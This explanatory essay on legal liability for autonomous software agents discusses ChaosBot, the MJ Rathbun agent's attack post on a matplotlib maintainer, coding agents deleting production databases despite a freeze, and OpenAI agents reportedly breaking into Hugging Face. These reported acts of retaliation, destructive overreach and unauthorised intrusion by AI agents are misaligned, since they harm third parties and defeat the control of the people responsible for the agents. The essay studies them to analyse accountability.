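# Who is liable for the actions of an autonomous software agent that no one directly controls

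## What it means for no one to control a program

A software agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, changing files, spending money or running commands on other machines, without a person choosing each step. When such a program harms someone, a court cannot order the program to pay, so it must either hold a person or company liable or leave the loss with the victim. Finding who is liable gets harder as the people behind a program give up control of it, and in a few projects they have done so deliberately.

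One of these was ChaosBot, a project on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It dates from May 22, 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A day later it topped the list of newcomers in Changelog Nightly's *chaos, viper, RotatingText and more!* (2017), with 979 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 918 of them new.

ChaosBot's README, the page that introduces the project, described a "social coding experiment" in which the public would direct the software. Anyone could copy the code, edit it and propose the edit through a pull request. Visitors voted with thumbs-up and thumbs-down symbols or with a review. If enough of them approved, ChaosBot merged the change into its own code and restarted itself to run the new version, without anyone having to act after the vote.

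At first, the program weighted each vote by the logarithm of the voter's follower count on GitHub, with some low follower count as the base. If the base were 10, a voter with 10 followers would have a weight of 1, a voter with 1,000 followers a weight of 3, and a voter with a million followers a weight of 6. Well-known programmers had more say, but not enough to outweigh everyone else. A proposal also needed a minimum level of votes, which depended on how many people were watching the project. A later version of ChaosBot's README leaves out the weighting and instead gives a voting window of two or three hours.

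The program ran on a cheap rented cloud machine with one processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory. It had root access, so it could install software and change anything on the machine. It had no set purpose. The README listed a few possible futures, including a useful public service, self-destruction and "Be malicious."

Someone still had to restart the server by hand when a merged change broke the code. They also added one to a public tally of the program's "deaths", which stood at two in the early README and nine in the later one. Users also changed the constitution. One change replaced democracy with anarchy and crashed the server, so democracy was restored. Another put a single user in charge, who later gave up the power. The last change to the code dates from January 2019.

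OpenChaos, a 2026 project, applies the same idea to a website. Users vote on proposed code changes, and the most popular one is merged. In the second week, voters decided by a net 788 votes to merge a proposal every day, according to *I let the internet vote on what code gets merged weekly*, by the founder, Max. Voters can change anything, including the voting rules, although OpenChaos's README allows the maintainer to reject obviously malicious code. In those first weeks, Max also merged the proposals personally and, when a bug hid older ones from voters, fixed it immediately without a vote. A proposal to automate merging was already in the queue.

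Both projects were fairly playful experiments, but programs that merge their own changes now do ordinary work as well. *Earning Merge Authority* (2026), a blog post under the byline of an AI coding program named Bob, describes one. The program's creator, Erik, could not review its proposals fast enough, and half of its working sessions ended with everything waiting for his review. In March 2026 he let it merge its own changes to documentation, tests and build settings once they had passed automatic checks. Changes to the program's own operating instructions still need a human review. The share of blocked sessions fell to 20%, over a sample of only ten sessions. Erik gave up some control to save time, which is a far more common reason than the curiosity behind the two experiments.

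### Four things the phrase can mean

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, defines autonomy as the ability to complete objectives "with limited or no human input, control or oversight". That definition covers several conditions. Someone who says that no one controls a program may mean that no one chose what it did, that no one could have predicted it, that no one can stop it, or that no one can identify who is behind it. A program can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and they matter at different points in a lawsuit.

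Choice bears on whether anyone intended or authorised the harm. People chose ChaosBot's code through a long series of changes, each written by a contributor and approved by voters. The person who rented the server did not have to agree to any of them. A majority chose anarchy, but nothing in the record suggests that they chose to crash the server. Many people therefore shared the choice of code, but perhaps no one chose a particular act of the running program.

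Prediction matters mostly to negligence, where a court asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Nobody in May 2017 could have predicted which proposals would win, and in that sense ChaosBot was out of control. But its README included a warning that it might turn malicious, and anyone who publishes such a warning will struggle to argue later that they could not have foreseen any harm. The Law Commission raises this difficulty about AI in general, where "unexpected outcomes are expected", meaning that some failure is likely even if the particular failure is a surprise.

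Someone could always have stopped ChaosBot. It ran on one machine, so the person who restarted it after each crash could have left it off, or the cloud company could have cut the power. Its root access complicates this slightly, because an approved change might have copied the program elsewhere, and a program running on many independent servers is much harder to stop.

ChaosBot was not fully anonymous either. Someone rented the server and registered the web address chaosthebot.com, and the contributors and voters all acted through GitHub accounts. Under GitHub's current terms of service, in effect since April 2026, a bot may not open an account. A human must set up any "machine account", accept the terms on its behalf and supply an email address. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Most free accounts do not require a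 real name, so a victim may know that someone is responsible without knowing who. The terms are also a contract between GitHub and its users, so a stranger who is harmed cannot simply collect damages under them.

A dispute from 2026 had almost the opposite pattern. A software agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a programmer there rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, which he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator, who had started the program, eventually came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it before it was published. The operator had supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had switched between AI models from several companies, so that no single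 company could see everything the program was doing.

If that account is true, no one chose the attack. The target estimates a 75% chance that the program acted on its own, a 20% chance that an operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as a program. It is debatable whether anyone could have predicted the attack. The program's configuration file called it a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", though the program may have written parts of that file itself. The operator could have stopped the program but left it running for six days after the post appeared. A lawyer for the target could plausibly argue that the operator was careless, but could not name a defendant because the operator is still anonymous.

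### Persons, claims and gaps

Courts impose liability on legal persons, which can hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in their own names. Human beings have legal personality, and legislation gives it to companies. The Law Commission also mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. As the river shows, legal personality does not require intelligence. A legal system grants this status, usually with some arrangement for who will speak for the new person and what it will own. For example, an English company must register with the state and name its directors for its owners to have limited liability.

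Software is not a legal person. The Law Commission says that AI systems cannot currently be sued or prosecuted. Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a robot named Sophia in 2017, which some commentators put down to publicity. Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho was the first, in 2022, with a law under which artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" (*Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, the weather, plants or bodies of water. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had introduced or enacted laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*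 counts bills in twelve states, of which Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. One aim of the bills is to keep humans accountable for the harm that AI systems cause.

A human or a company may face two kinds of proceeding. In a civil case the victim sues, usually for money, and has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case the state prosecutes in order to punish, and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, which is hard to find in anyone when a program acted unasked. One event can lead to both kinds of case. Most disputes about software agents are likely to be about compensation, and a victim who wants it has to fit the facts to a recognised ground. The main ones are these:

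- Contract: someone who breaks a binding promise compensates the person to whom they made it.
- Agency: a principal answers for what a legal agent does with authority. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for the principal and under the principal's control, which a software agent, not being a person, cannot do.
- Vicarious liability: one person pays for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, as an employer does for an employee.
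- Negligence: someone who owed the victim reasonable care, and caused harm by failing to take it, pays for that harm.
- Product liability: the maker or seller of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes.
- Strict liability: in certain situations a person pays regardless of how much care they took. Product liability often works this way.

If none of these makes a person or company liable for the harm under existing law, there is a liability gap. The Law Commission says autonomy may create such gaps, and thinks they are more likely with highly autonomous systems, which are harder to predict and control. It also points out that a gap is not always a defect. Plenty of harm goes uncompensated when only humans are involved. For example, a driver who takes every reasonable precaution and still skids into a parked car may owe its owner nothing in negligence. Whether existing law leaves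 the victim without a defendant is therefore a separate question from whether that result is acceptable given what liability is for.

### The running case

An invented case will help test each ground. A bot merges changes to its own code, as ChaosBot did, and restarts itself after each one. One night it merges a change, restarts, and deletes a small company's customer database. No one told it to delete the database. Before that night, the company had never used or heard of the bot, and it has no contract with anyone connected to it. Nobody is injured, but the company loses $400,000.

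Deletions like the one in the invented case have already happened. In July 2025, a software agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding tool Cursor, running on an Anthropic model, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company called PocketOS in nine seconds with a single command. In both incidents, the people who suffered the loss had chosen to use the program and could look to their contract with its supplier. The company in the invented case has no such contract. Agents have also harmed outsiders. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI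 company Hugging Face, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes the suit that followed.

The bot's code, the fatal change and the $400,000 loss stay the same throughout. Only the people and the machines around the bot differ.

In version A, the bot runs on a single server belonging to one hobbyist, who set it going.

In version B, a company runs the bot for profit.

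In version C, the bot has no owner. It runs on servers that belong to 50 volunteers, and the money for those servers comes from a shared cryptocurrency wallet.

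## Finding the people behind the program

Before the company in the running case can sue, its lawyers have to work out who contributed to the deletion and what each person could have done to prevent it. It makes sense to start with a long list, because the lawyers know little about the bot at this stage, and someone who seems only distantly involved may have written the code that caused the deletion.

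### Who had a hand in it

The Law Commission divides making and using an AI system into seven steps: collecting data, training a model, designing the software around it, fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular task), testing the result, putting it into use and monitoring it afterwards. A different company may carry out each step, possibly in a different country, and some steps repeat after release. In the paper's example, a healthcare provider uses a diagnostic tool that outside firms built on another company's model. The provider could stop using the tool at any time but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data is far removed from the patient but may have greatly influenced how the tool works.

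Often, different people have the power to stop a program and the power to shape it, so lawyers need to ask who holds each. A bot that merges public proposals also involves people the Law Commission's account omits, such as contributors and voters.

| Role | Who it is in the running case | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the bot's AI model, if it has one | Train the model to avoid destructive commands |
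| Maker of the agent software | Whoever wrote the bot's first version | Make deletions wait for human approval |
| Operator | A: the hobbyist. B: the company running the bot. C: unclear | Restrict the bot's access, watch it, switch it off |
| Contributor | The author of the fatal change | Test the change first, or never propose it |
| Voters | Everyone who approved the change | Read it and vote against it |
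| Host | A: the hobbyist. B: the company or its cloud supplier. C: the 50 volunteers | Disconnect the server |
| Funder | A: the hobbyist. B: the company. C: whoever paid into the wallet | Stop paying |

In version A, one hobbyist fills three of the seven roles, so most of the investigation will concern one person. In version C, no volunteer could have stopped the bot by unplugging a server, because 49 others would still have been running it. Being on the list does not make anyone liable. The Law Commission says it is unclear what duties each participant in an AI supply chain owes, and liability is especially uncertain for people who only voted or supplied a server.

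Someone other than the operator may also be giving the program instructions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer who uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping program favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Lawyers who looked only at the user's requests would miss the cause of a bad purchase.

### Evidence and how it fails

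The company's own server log is the obvious place to start. It should show when the deletion happened, which login the bot used and the internet address that sent the command. The address may lead to a hosting provider, the provider's records to a customer, and the customer's payment details to a name. Any of these steps can fail. The address may belong to a relay that hides the real source, and the customer may have given a false name or paid in cryptocurrency.

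The machine that ran the program may hold better evidence. Cisco Talos, a security research group, points out that tools such as Claude Code leave a log of the user's prompts there, which could show whether someone ordered the deletion. But the operator usually has the log and can delete it. A program with root access, which ChaosBot had, could also delete it.

Code history helps identify contributors. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, stores an author and a date with every change. But Git takes the name and email address from the author's own settings, where anyone can enter false ones. The history also doesn't show who is running a particular copy. OpenClaw, the program behind the matplotlib dispute, is open source and runs on the user's own computer, according to Krebs on Security (2026), so its makers don't need to know who its users are.

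If a platform or host has the missing name, a court can order it to hand the name over. In the United States, the victim can usually sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask for a subpoena. English courts can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 House of Lords case, against someone who got mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently. American courts are more cautious if the alleged wrong is something the anonymous person said. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required the claimant to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim before it would consider unmasking the speaker. The company with the deleted database would probably have an easier time, since its complaint is about destruction rather than speech. But an order cannot recover records that no longer exist, and a foreign host may ignore it.

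Tracing an agent is much easier when a large company is responsible and admits it. OpenAI identified the agents that broke into Hugging Face as its own on July 21, 2026, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An anonymous hobbyist is unlikely to keep such good records or volunteer them.

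### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a change meant to make some of its code faster. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer who rejected it, explains on The Shamblog that the project requires a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the problem than fixing it would have taken, in order to teach a newcomer. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having.

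The program posted a reply, which Willison (2026) quotes: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The reply linked to a blog post with Shambaugh's name in the title. The post accused him of hypocrisy, attributed the rejection to insecurity and fear of competition, and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the program.

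No one knew who the operator was. The program's GitHub account was two weeks old and listed no affiliation or way to contact the operator, according to the software firm madewithlove. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove their claim by posting a unique key from one of the program's accounts. This would have shown that they controlled the accounts without revealing their name.

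He also collected the account's activity data, which showed that it was active continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack eight hours in. A person would have needed sleep, so this is good evidence that software was running the account. It is weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, since a human could have sent an instruction at any point. The times of day did not help to locate the operator, because much of the activity was in response to other people and probably reflected their waking hours.

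The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether a program could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told the program to set its own reminders, look for projects and blog about its work, partly so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. After it reported the angry reaction to its post, they told it to "act more professional". They had run the program on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but also kept the operator's name out of the accounts a victim would check first.

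Most of this account is impossible to verify. Shambaugh believes the program acted on its own, partly because it did the research and wrote the long posts too quickly for a person. He also noticed that the operator's statement contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the program's posts used straight ones, which suggests two different writers. But the operator had a reason to play down their part, and no one has published a log of their messages. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the program within two hours of the story going viral, so there was a way to make money from the attention, although Shambaugh suspects outsiders created it. He allows a small chance that a human was posing as the program, partly because an early study from Tsinghua University attributed 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for software agents, to humans posing as bots.

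Even if no one ordered the attack, it is unclear who wrote the combative lines in the program's configuration file. Some contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your" for "You're", and others read like AI writing. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines and the program, which could edit the file, added more. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that no one can call the program autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that the human is responsible either way. The first point is fair, but a court would have to decide the second. An operator who ordered the attack could face a claim for deliberate wrongdoing, while one who only left the program unsupervised would more likely face a claim for carelessness.

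Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, so it may never be possible to settle this from the logs. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to preserve the account, but the account's public posts do not include the operator's private messages.

A commenter on Hacker News urged Shambaugh to sue for defamation. Under American law, he would generally have to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about him to others, was at least careless about whether it was true, and harmed his reputation. He would also need the defendant's name. Another commenter thought GitHub could identify the operator if a court ordered it to, but a court following *Dendrite* would first want evidence of a false statement. Much of the post was speculation about Shambaugh's motives,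 which a court might treat as opinion. The invented details would be a better basis for a claim, if they were damaging enough.

One reader suggested that Shambaugh had become a public figure by giving interviews and blogging about the attack. If so, he would have to prove that the operator knew the statements were false or had serious doubts about them, which is very difficult if the operator never read the post. This argument is probably weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court said in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create this defence by making their victim a public figure. A lawsuit to unmask a hobbyist could also easily cost more than it recovered in damages. Shambaugh wrote on Hacker News that the episode had upended his life but that he did not expect lasting damage, largely because he had responded quickly.

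### Tying programs to people

Shambaugh wants rules that would make AI programs identifiable and their owners traceable, and would require platforms to enforce both. One way to do this is to give each program an agent identifier, a credential it presents when it connects to a website. A register would link the credential to a person or company. This could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can read but only the register can match to a name.

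The Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 21, 2026, would create a limited system of this kind. It mainly concerns programs that shop or manage accounts for consumers on large platforms. Under the June 2026 discussion draft from Warner's office, the provider of such a program would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before the program could use a platform's interface for such programs. People who run a program for themselves would also have to register. The user's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and the program would need the user's specific permission to pass its authority to another company's program. The program would also have to keep real-time records of its actions.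 NIST, the federal standards agency, would identify or write standards for checking a program's identity and registration, and platforms could refuse access if the provider had not registered.

These rules would do little to help the company in the running case. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, and programs that a user has authorised to act there. The bot does not fit that description. The draft also gives the records to the user, who may already have told the program to delete them, and gives a stranger who suffers harm no right to see them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill does not allocate losses when a program acts without authority. The bill also does not address programs that operate a user's own browser and so look like the user to the platform.

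Another difficulty is technical. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that reliable records of what a program did and why are not yet possible, and that when several programs interact, people often cannot trace a bad outcome to one of them. She thinks government could help advance the technology. Her objection probably matters more for proving fault than for finding a defendant, since a record of which registered program sent a command may be enough to identify the program's provider, even if no one can explain why the program sent it.

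Privacy is a harder problem. A Hacker News reader worried about how readily people would give up online privacy after this one incident, and predicted that abusive operators would not register anyway. American law gives anonymous speakers some protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and someone who publishes through a program may have the same reasons for hiding their name. Some readers expected the operator of MJ Rathbun to receive death threats if identified. Shambaugh withheld clues about the operator's location to avoid a witch hunt.

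A register that released names only under a court order would partly answer this objection, but someone would still have to hold the names. Goodman warns that the bill may assume the FTC is more independent than it is, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. Enforcement would also affect people who never use a software agent. MJ Rathbun's account looked human, so a platform might have to ask all its users to prove they are people in order to keep out unregistered programs like it.

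## Agency law: when the program's act counts as its operator's act

Suppose the lawyers in the running case trace the bot to a hobbyist or a company. Because no human sent the command that deleted the database, they still need a rule of attribution that treats the program's act as the act of that person or company. Courts usually do this by treating the program as its operator's tool. This rule is simpler than agency law, which governs people who get things done through others. A software agent does not meet the legal definition of an "agent", although programmers use the same word. The tool rule works well for contracts and public statements, but it is much less useful to a stranger who suffers an accident.

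### Why a program is not a legal agent

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it, although it is not legislation. Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal "manifests assent" to having a legal agent work on their behalf and under their control, and the legal agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the legal agent must put the principal's interests first.

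The principal's assent is the easy part of an agency relationship to establish. An operator who starts a program and gives it a task and passwords has shown clearly enough that they want it to act.

In law, someone who acts on another person's behalf owes that person a duty of loyalty. A program that books a flight also seems to act on its user's behalf, but it has no interests of its own to set aside, and whether it favours the user depends on how someone designed it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The program finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the program has a deal with that seller. A human who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. ChaosBot had no particular person to favour, since it ran whatever the voters approved.

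A principal can control a legal agent by giving instructions, assessing the work and ending the relationship. An operator can often do more, such as stop a program halfway through a task. But agency law also relies on the legal agent's fear of the consequences of disobedience, which include losing pay, covering the cost of an unauthorised deal and paying damages. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that these threats have no effect on software.

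The legal agent must also consent, and Desai and Riedl think software cannot. Someone builds it and someone launches it, but it never agrees to a relationship. The law generally judges agreement by outward words and conduct, but words create a commitment only if they come from someone capable of making one. A chatbot that replies "I'd be glad to" when a user asks it to book a flight has therefore not consented.

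The most basic requirement of an agency relationship is that the principal and the agent both be persons. According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a person for this purpose is a human being, a government body, or an organisation or other entity with legal personality. A company qualifies, but a dog, however intelligent, does not, and neither does a computer program.

The drafters left some room for change by writing that programs are not legal agents "at present". Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that they cited only one article in support and ignored earlier scholarship on the other side. Powell argues that they had in mind simple programs that follow preset steps, and that the law should recognise software as a person once it can respond to events its makers did not anticipate. This is a reasonable criticism of a comment written in 2006. But recognising the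 bot as a person would not help the company in the running case much, because a bot with no money cannot pay $400,000.

### The program as its operator's instrument

The Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" rather than as agents. Someone who schedules an email for midnight has sent it, even if they are asleep at the time. Under this instrument rule, the operator cannot escape responsibility by blaming the program.

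The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took this approach in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser whose built-in assistant shops on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, which covers anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the appeals court lifted that order because the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and the users were the people accessing Amazon. The judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the assistant does.

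More than one person may be using the tool, which makes it difficult to attribute its acts to one of them. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Perplexity's assistant ran on the user's own computer and the company's machines did not communicate with Amazon directly. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that many software agents now run on their supplier's servers, so the answer could depend on where the machine is. Wu would instead ask whose task the program was carrying out. If it was the user's, a court would presume that the program had the user's permission to be there. The presumption would end if the supplier used the session for its own purposes.

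The law blog internetcases suggests that courts consider how specifically a human defined the goal, whether the system was general-purpose or built to produce the outcome in dispute, and how far events followed ordinary, foreseeable use. Eric Goldman, who hosts McCarthy's post, comments there that he expects courts to look more closely at what suppliers do to help their users. He worries that no one can yet tell where courts will draw the line, and that finding out will be expensive for defendants.

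These tests suit a program that follows one user's orders, but they fit a bot like ChaosBot badly because its operator set no goal and a stranger wrote the harmful change. A court might find that the bot made the deletion on the contributor's behalf, or on no one's. The operator is still the most likely candidate, having switched the bot on and kept it running while strangers decided what it would do.

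### Contracts that no human knew about

For contracts, nearly every American state has adopted the instrument rule by enacting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates an action or responds to a message without human review. Despite the term, the drafters explained in their comments that such a program is a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

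Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A program and a person can also form a contract if the person does something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal, such as clicking a button marked "buy". For example, if a shop's stock program orders 500 boxes from a wholesaler's sales program overnight, the two companies have a contract, and ordinary contract law determines its terms. Without section 14, either company might argue that there was no agreement because no person knew about the order when it was placed.

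The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because a program helped to form it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under this condition, a thief who takes over a company's purchasing program does not necessarily bind the company. The Act does not specify when a program's action is attributable to a particular person.

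UETA assumes that programs act within preset limits. It also recognizes that software might one day act autonomously rather than just automatically, and suggests that courts could interpret "electronic agent" to include such software. Section 14 therefore probably covers a modern software agent, but it is less helpful when a deal goes wrong and a court has to determine what the parties knew.

The leading case on that question is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices from market data. In April 2017, after an incomplete password update, Quoine's own pricing program lost contact with other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Few orders remained on the platform, so B2C2's program didn't have enough data to calculate a price. It instead used one that its programmer,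 Maxime Boonen, had set for such situations, and offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether for about 10 bitcoin each, when the normal rate was about 0.04.

Quoine's platform then calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough to cover their loans. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would have sold for about 12 bitcoin at the normal rate. No one on either side knew about the trades as they happened.

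Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although under its terms completed orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, because its customers would never knowingly have paid 250 times the market price. Under Singapore law, a party's mistake about a fundamental term can make a contract void if the other party knew of the mistake. The judges therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs had done the trading.

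The majority looked to what the programmer, Boonen, knew or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine had to show that Boonen expected only a mistaken party ever to accept the 10-bitcoin price, and that he chose it to exploit such a mistake. Quoine did not show this, so the contracts stood and it was liable for reversing the trades.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and believed such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once. His approach seems better suited to unpredictable software, because it does not depend on what anyone was thinking months earlier. The majority stressed that the programs in the case were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A programmer can roughly foresee what such a program will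 do, but may have no idea what price a language model will offer. The majority's rule also depends on having an identifiable programmer. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's, but the code in the running case came from strangers.

### When the program exceeds its instructions

A human legal agent can bind the principal, the person they act for, in two main ways. The first is actual authority, which covers what the principal told the legal agent to do and whatever the legal agent reasonably understands to be part of the task. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who is told at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant uses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. This was probably within the assistant's authority, because the matter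 was urgent and the employer set no spending limit. In Riedl and Desai's version, the employer set a limit of $100, so an assistant who spends $150 has exceeded it and owes the employer the $50 difference.

Apparent authority binds a principal whose own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the legal agent has authority, even if the principal privately forbade the deal. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects both actual and apparent authority to influence cases about software. A user's commands and settings could be evidence of actual authority, as could a habit of letting the program do similar things. A business that puts a program on its website may lead customers to believe that the program speaks for it.

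Software can't pay back the $50 as a human assistant could, so either the operator or the seller has to bear the loss, unless the operator can recover it from the program's supplier. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping program that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees. The seller received an ordinary order from a customer's account with a valid payment card, and would expect to be paid. A court could require the customer to pay through apparent authority, or more quickly by treating the program as the customer's tool.

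Whether the law treats a program as an agent or as an instrument matters if the operator wants to disown a deal. A principal is not normally bound by an agent's acts outside both actual and apparent authority. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, therefore argues that agency law stops being useful "at precisely the point" where a program's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. If a program did something bizarre, its operator could accept the role of principal and then argue that the program had exceeded its authority. The operator could not argue this under the instrument rule, but might still be able to rely on mistake if the other side knew that something had gone wrong.

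The popular view that the law should treat software agents as legal agents calls for caution, because agency law also gives principals defences. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, takes this view because a company that uses human writers or negotiators is responsible for their errors and bound by their contracts. He is unlikely to want companies to have those defences, and in his examples the instrument rule would usually lead to the same result as agency law.

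Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can confirm that a program had permission to use a system, but cannot establish under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. For example, a junior employee might connect a software agent to the company's purchasing account without telling anyone. The login would work, but the employee may have had no authority to buy anything. The seller would have to show that the company, rather than the employee, had created the impression of authority.

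An operator can also become bound after the program has acted. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. Someone who discovers that their program has ordered a sofa, and keeps the sofa, will probably have to pay for it. In the running case, the deletion produced no benefit for the hobbyist or the company to accept.

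### Statements to customers and the public

An operator may also be liable for what its program tells people. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

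In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this submission remarkable and said it amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

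The case is famous mainly because a large company was willing to make the argument. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. Moffatt also had an unusually strong claim, because he was a customer using the airline's own website and he spent money based on what the chatbot told him.

A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected arguments that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling could help people who have never dealt with Google but are the subject of a false summary. Search engines have generally defended themselves by arguing that they only lead users to other people's words. Schneier thinks this defence fails once an AI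 model rewrites those words, because the company is then acting more like a newspaper.

If the ruling stands, even a tiny proportion of harmful errors in search summaries could produce a lot of claims. Schneier combines an error rate of about 10% with more than 5 trillion searches a year to estimate 16,000 faulty summaries every second. Most errors harm no one, and the true number is probably lower because the estimate assumes that every search produces a summary.

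English law may be heading in a similar direction. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues guidance on how existing law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026. This legal statement covers harm that no one caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, though they are likely to take it seriously. In the taskforce's view, a person may be liable for a program's statements if they adopted or authorised them, or held them out as their own (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). For defamation, the taskforce would ask whether the person "participated in, or authorised" the publication (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). A person is more likely to meet this test if they review the text before it appears, or if they deploy a program to publish statements in the course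 of business.

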